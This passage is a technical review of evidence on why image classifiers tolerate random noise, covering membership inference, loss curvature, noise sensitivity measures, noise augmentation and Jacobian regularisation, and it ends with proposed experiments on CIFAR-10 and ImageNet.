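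Newer attacks still find some difference between members and non-members, mostly by measuring the network's confidence. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) compares 14 attacks. On CIFAR-10 their scores ranged from 51.9 to 66.2, and the best attacks used simple measures of confidence. CIFAR-100 was easier to attack, with scores of up to 82.0. These results show that a network can treat its training images differently even when this has little effect on their distance from the boundary, but they don't establish how the network responds when noise is added to those images.

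### Peaks of confidence

Jalalzai and colleagues base their attack on the conjecture that a classifier's confidence forms a local peak around each training example and is flatter around new ones. If so, a training example would be harder to push across the decision boundary, because the classifier starts out more confident about it. But small disturbances would also change that confidence faster than they would for a new example, so the classifier would be more sensitive near its training data.

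They tested this on 2,000 artificial points with a network that had two hidden layers of ten units. They moved each point along the line joining it to the centre of the nearest other class, and compared the distribution of the network's highest class probability before and after. The distribution changed more detectably for training points than for test points. They measured the change with a p-value, which also depends on the number of points in each set, so unequal sets could have contributed to the difference. They also moved each point in only one direction, which is a poor stand-in for isotropic noise. Still, the experiment illustrates that a training example could be both further from the boundary and more sensitive than a new one.

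Confident, flat regions also exist close to images outside the training set. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes an attack that makes such images look like training images by changing them imperceptibly. As the changes push the network towards abnormally high confidence on an image, the norm of the input gradient collapses. A small gradient at an image is therefore weak evidence that training made the network insensitive there, since it may result only from high confidence, which flattens both the probabilities and the loss.

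### Curvature of the loss

Another way to compare images is by the curvature of the loss around them. The loss L(x) measures how little probability the network gives to the image's correct label. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ then raises the average loss by about

(σ²/2) Tr(H)

where Tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The gradient drops out because noise is as likely to point one way as the other. Low curvature therefore means that weak noise does little average damage to the prediction.

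In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) estimated the size of the curvature at every training image of several datasets. Their score is the average of ‖Hv‖² over random vectors v with entries of +1 and −1, which equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. They approximated Hv by comparing the gradient of the loss at the image with the gradient a short step away along v. They averaged each image's score over all epochs (passes through the training data).

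The images with the lowest curvature were typical, easily recognised members of their class, while those with the highest were rare, ambiguous or mislabelled. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 training images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of identical images with different labels. Garg and colleagues also gave wrong labels to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet18 until it had memorised them. A wrongly labelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time.

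This is hard to reconcile with a strict near-example account. The network fitted the mislabelled images too, yet their scores are among the highest, so here too, fitting an image does not seem to be enough to flatten the function around it. However, the scores include the epochs before the network had fitted these images, when the loss was still changing quickly around them. The scores do agree with an independent measure of memorisation by Feldman and Zhang, which compares each image's predictions between networks trained with and without it. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet.

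*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) supports the same conclusion with a theorem that puts an upper bound on how strongly a network memorises an example, based on the curvature there and the privacy properties of the training method. Where the bound is tight, the network cannot have strongly memorised an image with low curvature. Low curvature would then come mainly from an image's resemblance to many others, as the distribution-level version implies.

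Garg and colleagues report that with prolonged training, curvature falls at training images but keeps rising at validation images. The near-example account needs a divergence like this, but a uniform increase in the scale of the logits can also produce one.

For two classes, if the logits are affine near the image, the curvature is p(1 − p)‖g‖², where p is the probability of the correct label and g is the gradient of the logit gap. Doubling all the logits would leave every predicted label unchanged, but it would divide the curvature by about 750 at a training image with a gap of 8 and multiply it by almost 4 at a validation image with a gap of 0.1. We would therefore need to see the divergence in the logits as well before attributing it to a flatter function around the training images.

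### Training can raise sensitivity to noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured sensitivity in a way that a change of scale cannot affect. For a network with output vector f(x), they define

G_f = ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩

Here x and z are different test images, η is random noise of a fixed length, and the angle brackets denote an average. A G_f of 0.01 means the squared change in output caused by noise is 1% of the squared difference in output between two images. Multiplying all the outputs by five multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 25, so G_f is unchanged.

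They trained two modern convolutional networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNetB0, on subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each subset size, they trained 16 networks from different starting weights on different subsets, and measured each one on 500 test images. They kept the number of training steps constant, so networks with more data did not train for longer. In every case, G_f increased with the size of the training set.

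More accurate networks also tended to be more sensitive to noise. Across common architectures, the correlation between the logarithms of the test error and G_f was −0.43 for MNIST, −0.66 for a reduced version of ImageNet, −0.68 for Fashion-MNIST and about −0.85 for CIFAR-10. The better networks had instead learned to be insensitive to smooth deformations, such as a slight local stretching of the picture. The ratio of deformation sensitivity to noise sensitivity predicted the test error much better than either one alone, with a correlation of 0.97 on CIFAR-10.

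Novak and colleagues had found what seems to be the opposite result, that networks with lower sensitivity generalise better. But they related sensitivity to the gap between training and test accuracy, not to test error, and their Jacobian norm, unlike G_f, falls as a network becomes more confident.

G_f can increase even in a network with the same slope everywhere. If f is linear and its weight vector points along a direction in which the images have variance λ, noise of strength σ per pixel gives a G_f of σ²/(2λ). Melamed and colleagues identified 216 main directions in CIFAR-10, and the average variance along these is about 250 times the average along the others. A classifier that relied on fine detail in the low-variance directions would therefore have a G_f about 250 times as high as one that relied on broad features. Larger training sets may simply allow networks to use finer detail,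 which noise easily hides.

### Steep slopes at the boundary

Petrini and colleagues propose a different reason. They argue that a network must change its output sharply near the decision boundary to perform well, and that this raises its average sensitivity. Their example is an artificial dataset in which only one direction matters for the label. Two points with different labels can be very close together in this direction and far apart in all the others, and a network that has learned to ignore the other directions must still give them different outputs. If the points are 0.5 apart in the relevant direction and their outputs must differ by 2, the slope between them must reach at least 4. A larger training set will usually contain closer pairs and so require steeper slopes. The steep slope extends along the whole boundary because the network gives the same output to all points with the same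 relevant coordinate.

This would place most of the sensitivity at the boundary and leave the function fairly flat elsewhere, which is compatible with low sensitivity around most training images. However, the paper's main results are medians over test images, and a steep strip that affected only the few images close to the boundary would hardly change the median. The explanation works only if the noise carries a typical image into the steep region or the steep region extends to a typical image.

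The measurements at different noise strengths are more directly relevant to the claim about random inputs. For weak noise, G_f grows with the square of the noise length, as expected if the network is roughly linear on that scale, but the curves start to deviate from this at a length of about 1. Petrini and colleagues conclude that training does not change the average gradient under strong noise, which takes the images far from the data.

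Together with the rise in sensitivity under weaker noise, this would mean that training steepens the function near the data and leaves it unchanged far away. Under the near-example account, training should flatten the function near the data. The comparison is rough, though, because f(x + η) − f(x) adds up all the changes in f between the original image and the noisy one. Measuring the local slope at random inputs would require starting from those inputs and adding a little more noise. G_f is also divided by the variation between test images, so a result about G_f is hard to translate into one about the unscaled slope.

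### How pooling lets noise accumulate

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) looked for the mechanism behind this rise in sensitivity in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*. They focused on spatial pooling, in which a network combines the values at neighbouring positions and so loses information about each feature's exact position. Some networks have built-in pooling layers, and others can learn to pool by making the weights of a filter nearly equal. In VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother in this way during training.

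Averaging suppresses noise whose mean is zero, because the average of n independent noise values with standard deviation s has a standard deviation of only s/√n. But a ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, so noise that passes through it no longer averages to zero. For pure Gaussian noise, the mean after the ReLU is about 0.4s, and averaging leaves this positive background at every position.

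To study the effect in isolation, Tomasini and colleagues trained networks to classify images with just two bright pixels by the distance between them. Averaging over A positions spreads each bright pixel across those positions with a height of 1/A, so the squared difference between two images is proportional to A × (1/A)², or 1/A. The squared background from the noise stays the same. Noise sensitivity, the ratio of this background to the squared difference, therefore grows in proportion to A. They derive this scaling for the hidden layers and confirm it in trained networks.

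Real photographs contain much more than two bright pixels, so the scaling need not carry over exactly. But the mechanism might help explain why networks so often give noisy images the same few labels. The background is nearly the same for every draw of the noise, so it pushes the outputs in a consistent direction, whereas the formula for a flat boundary assumes that the noise pushes towards the boundary as often as away from it.

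The correlation between accuracy and noise sensitivity also held when Tomasini and colleagues added a small amount of white noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, so it is not due only to training on clean images.

These results are also compatible with the noise damping that Arora and colleagues observed in VGG-19. They compared the noise in a layer with the length of the whole signal, while G_f compares it with the difference between images. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the signals for different images can have a large part in common. If signals of length 10 differ between images by 1, an error of length 0.1 is 1% of the signal but 10% of the difference. If training makes the common part large enough, a network can damp noise relative to the whole signal while G_f increases.

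### How far the label persists

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) directly count flipped labels, which G_f and the curvature do not measure. They define an image's persistence as the largest σ up to which at least a chosen share of its noisy copies, usually 70%, keep the label. To find it, they sample noisy copies at one noise level, check the share that keep the label, and repeatedly halve the range of possible values. With two classes and a flat boundary at distance r from the image, the persistence for a 70% share would be about 1.9r.

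The MNIST experiments used convolutional networks of increasing width. In networks with at least 32 channels, the average persistence was 0.77 to 0.83 for natural digits and 0.08 to 0.09 for adversarial ones. The adversarial changes had a root-mean-square size of about 0.1 per pixel. So closeness to the data does not by itself make a network tolerant of noise. A digit can keep its label in 70% of noisy copies at σ = 0.8, while an adversarial image only an eighth as far from the digit as those copies can lose its own label at about σ = 0.08.

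Bell and colleagues measured persistence on goldfinch images from the ImageNet validation set. Natural images had about 3 times the persistence of adversarial ones in AlexNet and 13 times in VGG-16. Along a straight line from a goldfinch to an adversarial image that VGG-16 labelled an indigo bunting, persistence dropped suddenly at the decision boundary. They take this as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class. If the boundary were flat, points at the same distance on either side would have the same persistence. The geometric explanation can therefore work well for natural images but fail for nearby adversarial ones.

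The contrast does not hold in the most heavily regularised MNIST network, which had a single layer. There, adversarial images had a persistence of 12.22 and natural ones 1.92. The attack had to alter the digits so much that it moved them deep into the other class. Persistence therefore depends strongly on a point's position relative to the boundary, even in a very simple network.

These experiments compare natural images only with adversarial ones, so they don't test whether networks tolerate more noise near the data than near random static. They also don't compare training images with new ones. AlexNet and VGG-16 are old networks, so their persistence is a poor guide to how much noise current vision models withstand.

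### More sensitive outputs, equally stable labels

A simple case shows how a network can become much more sensitive by the measure of Petrini and colleagues and still keep its labels. Suppose a two-class network has an output of +m for half of the images and −m for the other half, and labels each image by the sign. The mean squared difference between two random images is then 2m². If noise changes the output by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s, G_f is s²/(2m²), and the label flips with probability

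Φ(−m/s) = Φ(−1/√(2G_f))

The probability that noise flips the label is less than one in a trillion for a G_f of 0.01, about 0.08% for 0.05, and 1.3% for 0.1. An experimenter who counted labels would see almost no difference between the first two cases, even though noise sensitivity is five times higher in the second. Real outputs vary more than this, and the labels of images near the boundary would flip much more often.

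By the same reasoning, a training-set member with an output of 1.5m could be 30% more sensitive to noise than a new image with an output of m, and its label would still flip less often. Membership attacks would correctly identify it as unusually robust. The attacks therefore support the claim that members have larger margins, at least in overfitted networks, but not that the network is less sensitive around them.

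Membership studies compare images within one network, while Petrini and colleagues compare networks trained on different amounts of data. As the training set grows, training-set members lose most of their advantage over non-members, and sensitivity at test images rises. We would expect neither trend if a network resisted noise mainly by becoming insensitive around individual training examples. But these studies did not track flip rates at a fixed noise level, so they don't establish how label stability itself changes with the amount of training data.

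Petrini and colleagues measured only test images, so they could have missed a low sensitivity confined to training images. Membership studies include both training and test images, but their only result for each image is a guess about whether it was in the training set, which does not separate the logit gap from the slope. Neither kind of study measured the slope at random inputs with the same margin as the photographs. The available measurements on photographs therefore cannot confirm the contrast between data and random inputs that Novak and colleagues found on MNIST, but they make it unlikely that this contrast depends on an image having been in the training set.

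## Experiments that change the training data

Measuring a trained network's slopes, logit gaps and margins cannot establish which of them keeps its labels stable under noise, because all three come from the same training run. By changing the training data, an experimenter can vary what the network learns about noise and check whether its robustness changes as well. If networks resist noise because they reject it near their training examples, a network that becomes less sensitive around its training images should keep its labels under stronger noise.

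What the network learns about random inputs should matter less than what it learns near its training images. Adding moderate noise to a photograph produces a noisy photograph rather than static, so the network's behaviour on static can affect its resistance to noise only indirectly, through the weights it uses for both. The account contrasts images with random inputs, but only the behaviour near the images could directly cause the resistance.

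Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, mostly to build better classifiers, and have seldom measured everything that a test of the account needs.

### What small noise adds to the training error

Noise augmentation trains a network to give the original labels to noisy copies of its images. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that training with small noise amounts to penalising the network's sensitivity at the training examples.

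Suppose the network has outputs y_k(x), the target t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the training error is the average of Σ_k (y_k(x) − t_k)². Each time an image comes up, we add fresh noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ² per pixel. A Taylor expansion gives

y_k(x + ξ) ≈ y_k(x) + Σ_i ξ_i ∂y_k/∂x_i + ½ Σ_ij ξ_i ξ_j ∂²y_k/∂x_i∂x_j

We put this into the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ_i average to zero, and ξ_i ξ_j averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. To order σ², this leaves

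noisy error ≈ clean error + σ²‖J‖² + σ² Σ_k (y_k − t_k) Tr(H_k)

where J is the Jacobian, H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of output k, and the last two terms are averages over the training examples.

The final term can be negative, which would make it a strange penalty, but Bishop shows that it drops out at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the outputs that minimise the total error equal the average target at each input, apart from a correction of order σ². The average of y_k − t_k is then itself of order σ², so the whole term is of order σ⁴. Only σ²‖J‖² remains. (Bishop's error function includes a factor of ½, so his penalty is half as large.)

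This penalty equals the expected squared change in the output under small noise, so noise augmentation trains for low sensitivity around the training examples. It does so because the target stays the same when noise changes the input. *Noise & pattern* (2025) studies networks trained to reproduce their input image, where the penalty pulls the Jacobian towards the identity matrix instead of zero.

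Penalizing a classifier's sensitivity at the training examples can also reduce it elsewhere. For a linear network, the second derivatives are zero, so the formula holds exactly for noise of any strength. Along a direction in which the data have variance λ, the best weight with noise is λ/(λ + σ²) times the best weight without it. If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average variance is about 0.84 along the 216 main directions that Melamed and colleagues identified and 0.0034 along the others. Noise of σ = 0.1 then leaves 99% of the weight in a typical main direction and 25% in a typical minor one. The classifier comes to rely on broad features, and it is equally insensitive at a training image, a new image and static, although noise was added only to the training images.

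With cross-entropy, the penalty has a loophole. For two classes it becomes

(σ²/2) p(1 − p) ‖g‖²

where p is the probability of the correct class and g is the gradient of the logit gap. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, reach the same kind of term by a different route and call it a curvature penalty on the loss. A network can reduce it by flattening the gap or, as with the loss curvature that Garg and colleagues measured, simply by becoming more confident. Stronger noise closes the loophole, because larger logits make errors more costly once some noisy copies cross the boundary. But noise of that strength takes us outside the range of Bishop's expansion, and it trains the network to keep its labels by whatever means work, not necessarily by lowering its slope.

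### Gaussian noise in training

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 to between 0% and 100% of the images, with ten runs for each setting. On test images that all had noise of the same strength as in training, adding noise to just 5% of the training images raised accuracy substantially, and the gains levelled off at about 10%. Accuracy on clean test images stayed fairly stable with σ = 0.1 but fell with the two stronger noise levels as the noisy share grew.

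The figures are clearer for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Networks trained only on clean images classified about 25% of test images correctly when the noise affected 20% of the pixels in each image. Adding noise to 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91%. Salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels moves an image roughly as far as Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. Training on clean images alone had evidently not taught the networks to ignore noise of this kind and size.

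The 5% result also shows that the learned insensitivity to noise extends beyond the neighbourhoods of the training images that received noise. Adding noise to 2,250 training images improved accuracy on 10,000 noisy test images, none of which the network had seen, with or without noise. The network must therefore have learned something about noise that carries over to other photographs, as the distribution-level version predicts. The experiment measured accuracy only on test images, so it does not show whether accuracy on the training images improved even more.

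Wiemann and colleagues made one noisy pass through the training data after every five clean ones, instead of adding noise to a share of the data. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 from scratch. For ImageNet, they continued training a pretrained ResNet50 and a pretrained vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. They tested the models on images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Three are kinds of noise, and the others include blur, fog and compression. The table gives error rates with and without the passes of Gaussian noise.

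| Network and data | Gaussian noise in training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | no | 25.7% | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | yes | 24.9% | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | no | 25.8% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | yes | 25.5% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | no | 20.1% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
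| Vision transformer, ImageNet | yes | 19.5% | 66.1% | 64.3% |

If the averages weight every corruption equally, they imply that the error rate on the three kinds of noise fell from about 75% to 65% on CIFAR-100. It fell from about 79% to 73% for the vision transformer, but only from 93% to 92% for ResNet50.

In these runs, noise training also improved clean accuracy slightly, but this depended on keeping the noisy updates small. On CIFAR-100, Wiemann and colleagues had scaled them to 0.4 times the size of the clean updates. Scaling them to twice the size of the clean updates lowered the error rate over all corruptions further, from 47.5% to 43.5%, but raised the clean error rate from 24.9% to 26.9%, which is worse than with no noise. More frequent noisy passes could also reduce clean accuracy.

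The last column of the table shows that training on Gaussian noise also made the networks better at classifying blurred, foggy and compressed images. Lower sensitivity to isotropic noise does not obviously explain this, which makes the results hard to interpret causally. Wiemann and colleagues attribute much of the gain to optimisation, arguing that the noisy passes move the network out of narrow minima and into wider ones. If so, noise augmentation changes both the features the network relies on and the solution it reaches, and we can't attribute the added robustness solely to lower sensitivity near the training examples.

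### Penalising the slope directly

A cleaner experiment adds the penalty directly to the training loss, without any noisy images. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) does this with the squared Jacobian norm of the logits. Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, so it is estimated from the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the logits. With this estimate, training on MNIST took only about 1.3 times as much computation as it did without the penalty. The table compares the penalty with two common ways of limiting overfitting: weight decay, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both measures come from test images.

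| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

The penalty applied only to training images, but the slope at test images also fell about thirtyfold on both datasets, which again shows that the effect extends beyond the training examples. The networks also withstood isotropic noise better than those trained in the other three ways, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is the best available evidence that lowering sensitivity at the training examples can make a classifier more resistant to noise.

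Robustness improved much less than the slope fell. If the logit gaps had stayed the same, a thirtyfold fall in the slope would have moved the decision boundary about thirty times further away. Hoffman and colleagues report that a stronger penalty can typically double the distance to an error without much loss of clean accuracy. The two figures need not describe the same network, but the discrepancy suggests that most of the fall in the slope came with smaller logit gaps. A penalty on the logits can easily have this effect, since a network can reduce the penalty just by scaling all its logits down.

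The slope also can't usefully fall below a certain minimum. Walker and colleagues point out that on each linear region the logit gap is a slope term plus a constant, and weight decay limits the constant. To keep a gap of γ at an image x, the slope must then be at least (γ − c)/‖x‖, where c is the largest constant that weight decay allows. A classifier that became completely insensitive at its training images would have to rely on the constants alone, which they show hurts its performance.

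Hoffman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with three strengths of the penalty. The penalty made the network more resistant to adversarial attacks but did not visibly improve its resistance to isotropic noise, which they suggest was already strong. This is weak evidence of no effect, because they ran each setting only once and their strongest penalty was a tenth of the one they used on the smaller datasets. The result still fits poorly with the near-example account, because ImageNet is the dataset most like the photographs that the account is supposed to explain. It doesn't fit the geometric explanation perfectly either. With a flat boundary, a larger margin should protect against both attacks and noise, although noise resistance may already have been too high for the tests to show a gain.

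### Teaching a network to recognise static

Other researchers changed what a network learns about random inputs. The idea goes back at least to Bromley and Denker (1993), who trained digit classifiers to reject meaningless images by including such images in the training data (*Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*). Rejecting a meaningless image is a different ability from damping noise on a real digit.

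Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an eleventh class of random noise images. They trained it on twelve selections of the photographs, with and without noise images that outnumbered the photographs five to one, and averaged 50 runs for each. The networks learned to separate photographs from noise almost perfectly, mistaking at most about 5 in 10,000 test photographs for noise. Adding the noise images raised accuracy on clean photographs in eleven of the twelve cases. Gains were 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points with the smallest selections and 0.2 to 1.4 points with the largest.

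The benefit doesn't come simply from having a class for meaningless images, because the kind of image mattered. Gaussian noise helped only if its standard deviation was large enough. Mixing noise of several means, strengths and scales lowered accuracy, as did using a class of images in a single solid colour.

The eleven-class experiment doesn't establish whether training on static makes a network more or less resistant to noise added to photographs, because Fan and Yezzi didn't add noise to the real photographs and check whether the networks' labels changed. They did test robustness to adversarial examples, but in a different experiment, where they removed training images that the network consistently misclassified.

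Adding a noise class to the training data could make a network less resistant to noise. Fan and Yezzi propose that the noise class pushes the decision boundaries towards the centre of each photographic class, which would shrink the margins. The network could also mislabel noisy photographs as noise. In one set of tests, their static had a standard deviation of 70 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph with added noise of σ = 0.27 has as much pixel-to-pixel speckle as that static, so a network that recognises static by its speckle might well label the photograph as noise. More label changes of this kind would not mean that the network had become worse at telling dogs from cats.

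Such a result would also be little evidence for or against the account's contrast in sensitivity. If a network confidently labels static as noise, its output probabilities barely change near static, so the extra class could remove the contrast in the Jacobian norm between photographs and random inputs. If the contrast disappeared and the network still kept its photographic labels under noise as well as before, the contrast could not have been protecting those labels.

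### Training images buried in noise

Insensitivity around individual training examples cannot explain noise resistance when the training images are noisy enough. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) gave each pixel of every training image a probability p of being replaced by a random value between 0 and 1. They kept the labels correct and tested the networks on clean images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (a set of handwritten Japanese characters).

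The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. At p = 0.75, where a person can barely recognise the training images, the networks correctly classified about 80% to 90% of clean MNIST digits and about 70% to 80% of the images in the other two datasets. At p = 0.8 they still scored about 70% or more on all three. Accuracy did not fall to 10%, the rate expected from guessing, until p approached 1.

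At p = 0.8, the replacement moves a digit about 14 units, while two MNIST digits are typically about 10 units apart. If a region around a clean digit were large enough to contain its corrupted copy, it would also contain digits of every other class, so the network can't have learned to give one label throughout each such region.

What it does learn is surprisingly simple when p is close to 1. For a clean test image with pixel values x_k, it chooses the class i with the largest value of

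Σ_k x_k (m_ik − m_k)

where m_ik is the average of pixel k over the clean training images of class i, and m_k is its average over all the training images. In other words, the network compares the test image with the average image of each class, although it has never seen a clean image.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive this rule for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Such a network's output is a weighted sum of the similarities between the test image and the training images. When the training images are nearly pure noise, all pairs of them are about equally similar, so all the examples of a class get the same weight. Adding up the similarities to a class's examples is then the same as measuring the similarity to their average. The noise mostly cancels in the sum, while the faint traces of the original images accumulate.

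With N training images, C classes and d pixels, the squared signal relative to the variance of the noise grows in proportion to

(1 − p)² d N/C

For p = 0.97, 784 pixels and one image per class, this ratio is about 0.7, so a single example carries almost no usable information. With 400 images per class, the ratio is about 280. In experiments on MNIST, it grew with the number of images and pixels with an exponent of 1.03, close to the predicted 1.

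The theory holds only over a narrow range of p. In a closer test with wider networks, squared error and 4,000 training images, it matched the average logits almost perfectly at p = 0.97, but the networks began to deviate from it below about p = 0.9. The striking accuracies at 0.75 and 0.8 therefore come from networks that have learned more than the class averages. The rule also works only if the class averages are informative. Tahmassebpur and colleagues do not claim that networks would do equally well on every dataset.

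These accuracies are for clean test images, so on their own they measure what a network can learn from noise, not how well it withstands noise. A further MNIST experiment varied the corruption of the training and test images separately. For each level of corruption in the test images, the network did best when the training images were corrupted to about the same level. Training at p = 0.65 gave the best overall performance for someone who doesn't know the test level in advance. Training on clean images therefore leaves a network less resistant to this kind of noise than it could be, even on a dataset as easy as MNIST.

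The network's scores are linear in the pixels, so it is exactly as sensitive at a training image as at a new image or at static. This matters more for the near-example account than the network's accuracy does, because it shows that a network can learn a useful rule from very noisy images while being equally sensitive everywhere, as global smoothness describes. In the theory, the network also fits every corrupted training image exactly, but this memorisation only adds random fluctuations to its outputs on clean images and doesn't help to classify them.

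### From added noise to ordinary training

Noise augmentation and Jacobian penalties show that insensitivity near the training examples can produce robustness. The near-example account goes further and claims that this insensitivity is why networks trained on clean images are robust. Bishop's penalty comes from the added noise, so it is absent from clean training. Ma and Ying's stability argument provides a possible substitute, a limit on the slope at the training examples that comes through the weights, but nobody has shown that this limit is strong enough to affect how networks label noisy images.

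The experiments also show the largest gains where ordinary networks fail, but the account is meant to explain why those networks succeed under weaker noise. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails when salt-and-pepper noise covers a fifth of the pixels, so training with noise can help a great deal. Under weaker noise, an added penalty may not help because the network already resists the noise, which is perhaps what happened on ImageNet.

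A more telling experiment would make a network's outputs more sensitive to small changes around its training images, while keeping its accuracy and margins the same, and check whether noise then changes more labels. Training on random labels does make networks more sensitive, but it also destroys their accuracy on new images, so it cannot isolate the effect of sensitivity. None of these experiments separately varied the noise near photographs and the training on static in otherwise identical networks, then compared how well training images and new images keep their labels.

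## Tests on natural images that would decide the question

Three proposed experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could distinguish the near-example account from its rivals. Nobody seems to have run them in this form, but each builds on published methods. The first compares a network's sensitivity to noise at photographs and at random inputs, before and after training. The second compares the effect of noise on the same image in networks that were trained on it and networks that were not. The third trains otherwise identical networks to ignore noise either near their training images or at random inputs, then counts how often noise changes the labels they assign to photographs.

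### Sensitivity at five kinds of point

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* is the closest precedent for such a test on photographs. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the number of linear regions around the data rose and then fell late in training, as it did on MNIST. Batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network during training, removed or greatly delayed the gain in adversarial robustness that otherwise appeared late in training. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet, the number of regions kept rising. A new comparison should therefore include networks with and without batch normalisation and repeat the measurements throughout training.

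The test should also use more than one kind of random input and measure the response to noise directly. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) compared training digits, test digits and two kinds of random image, using MNIST digits shrunk to 6 by 6 pixels. It found more linear regions around training digits than around arbitrary points, the reverse of what Novak and colleagues found. The networks were tiny and the counts were upper bounds, so this is weak evidence against the MNIST contrast, but it shows how much such counts can depend on the set-up.

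The proposed experiment adds noise at 5,000 points of each of these kinds:

- **Training images.**
- **Held-out images**, which the experimenter sets aside at random from the same collection before training.
- **Blends** of two held-out images. A plain average of two unrelated images has only about 71% of their typical contrast, so the experimenter subtracts the average image of the dataset, adds the two images with weights of 0.71 each, and adds the average back.
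- **Noise with the frequency spectrum of photographs.**
- **White noise**, with independent pixels and the same length as a typical photograph after subtracting the average image.

The spectrum describes how much of an image consists of broad shapes (low spatial frequencies) and how much of fine detail (high ones). In photographs, the strength of a component falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained vision networks on random images with similar spectra instead of photographs. When they also imitated the colours and textures of natural images, a simple classifier using the learned features correctly labelled 56% of images from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 11% for features from an untrained network. Such noise evidently has much in common with photographs, although it shows no objects.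 They chose the steepness of each spectrum at random, but the dataset's average spectrum would be better for the experiment proposed here.

Each step down the list changes roughly one thing:

- Training images differ from held-out images only in whether the network trained on them. This requires both to come from the same source. In a study of 180 face recognition models, *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) found that non-members from other datasets made the effect of membership look larger than it was.
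- Blends keep the edges and textures of real photographs but show no possible scene, so comparing them with held-out images isolates realism.
- Spectrum noise has about the same mix of frequencies as the blends, but no edges or objects.
- White noise has the same length as spectrum noise but far more fine detail.

Matching the lengths matters because a network's confidence at random inputs depends on their distance from the origin. The match will not be perfect. If pixel values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 5% of white-noise pixels fall outside the valid range from 0 to 1, and clipping them shortens the image slightly.

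The measurements before training are needed because an untrained network may already respond differently to photographs and static. Let S be the mean squared change in the logits when noise is added. The contrast that training creates is then

C = [S(white noise)/S(training images)] after training ÷ [the same ratio] before training

Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change C. If the ratio is 1.5 before training and 6 afterwards, C is 4, but training could have produced this by flattening the function near the photographs or by steepening it at static. To find out which, the experimenter can divide S by the variation between held-out images, as Petrini and colleagues do in G_f, using the same divisor at all five kinds of point.

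### Labels, logits, margins and frequencies

At each point, the experimenter adds noise at levels from about σ = 0.02 to 0.5 and records whether the label changes and how much the gap between the top two logits and the class probabilities change. The probabilities are useful mainly for comparison with the MNIST results, because softmax saturation distorts them.

The experimenter then repeats each comparison among points with similar margins, estimating each point's margin by running several attacks and taking the length of the shortest successful step. The unmatched comparison is still necessary, because if training protects its examples by pushing the decision boundary away from them, matching by margin would hide the whole effect. Recording the logit gap and its slope separately would show which of them produced the larger margin.

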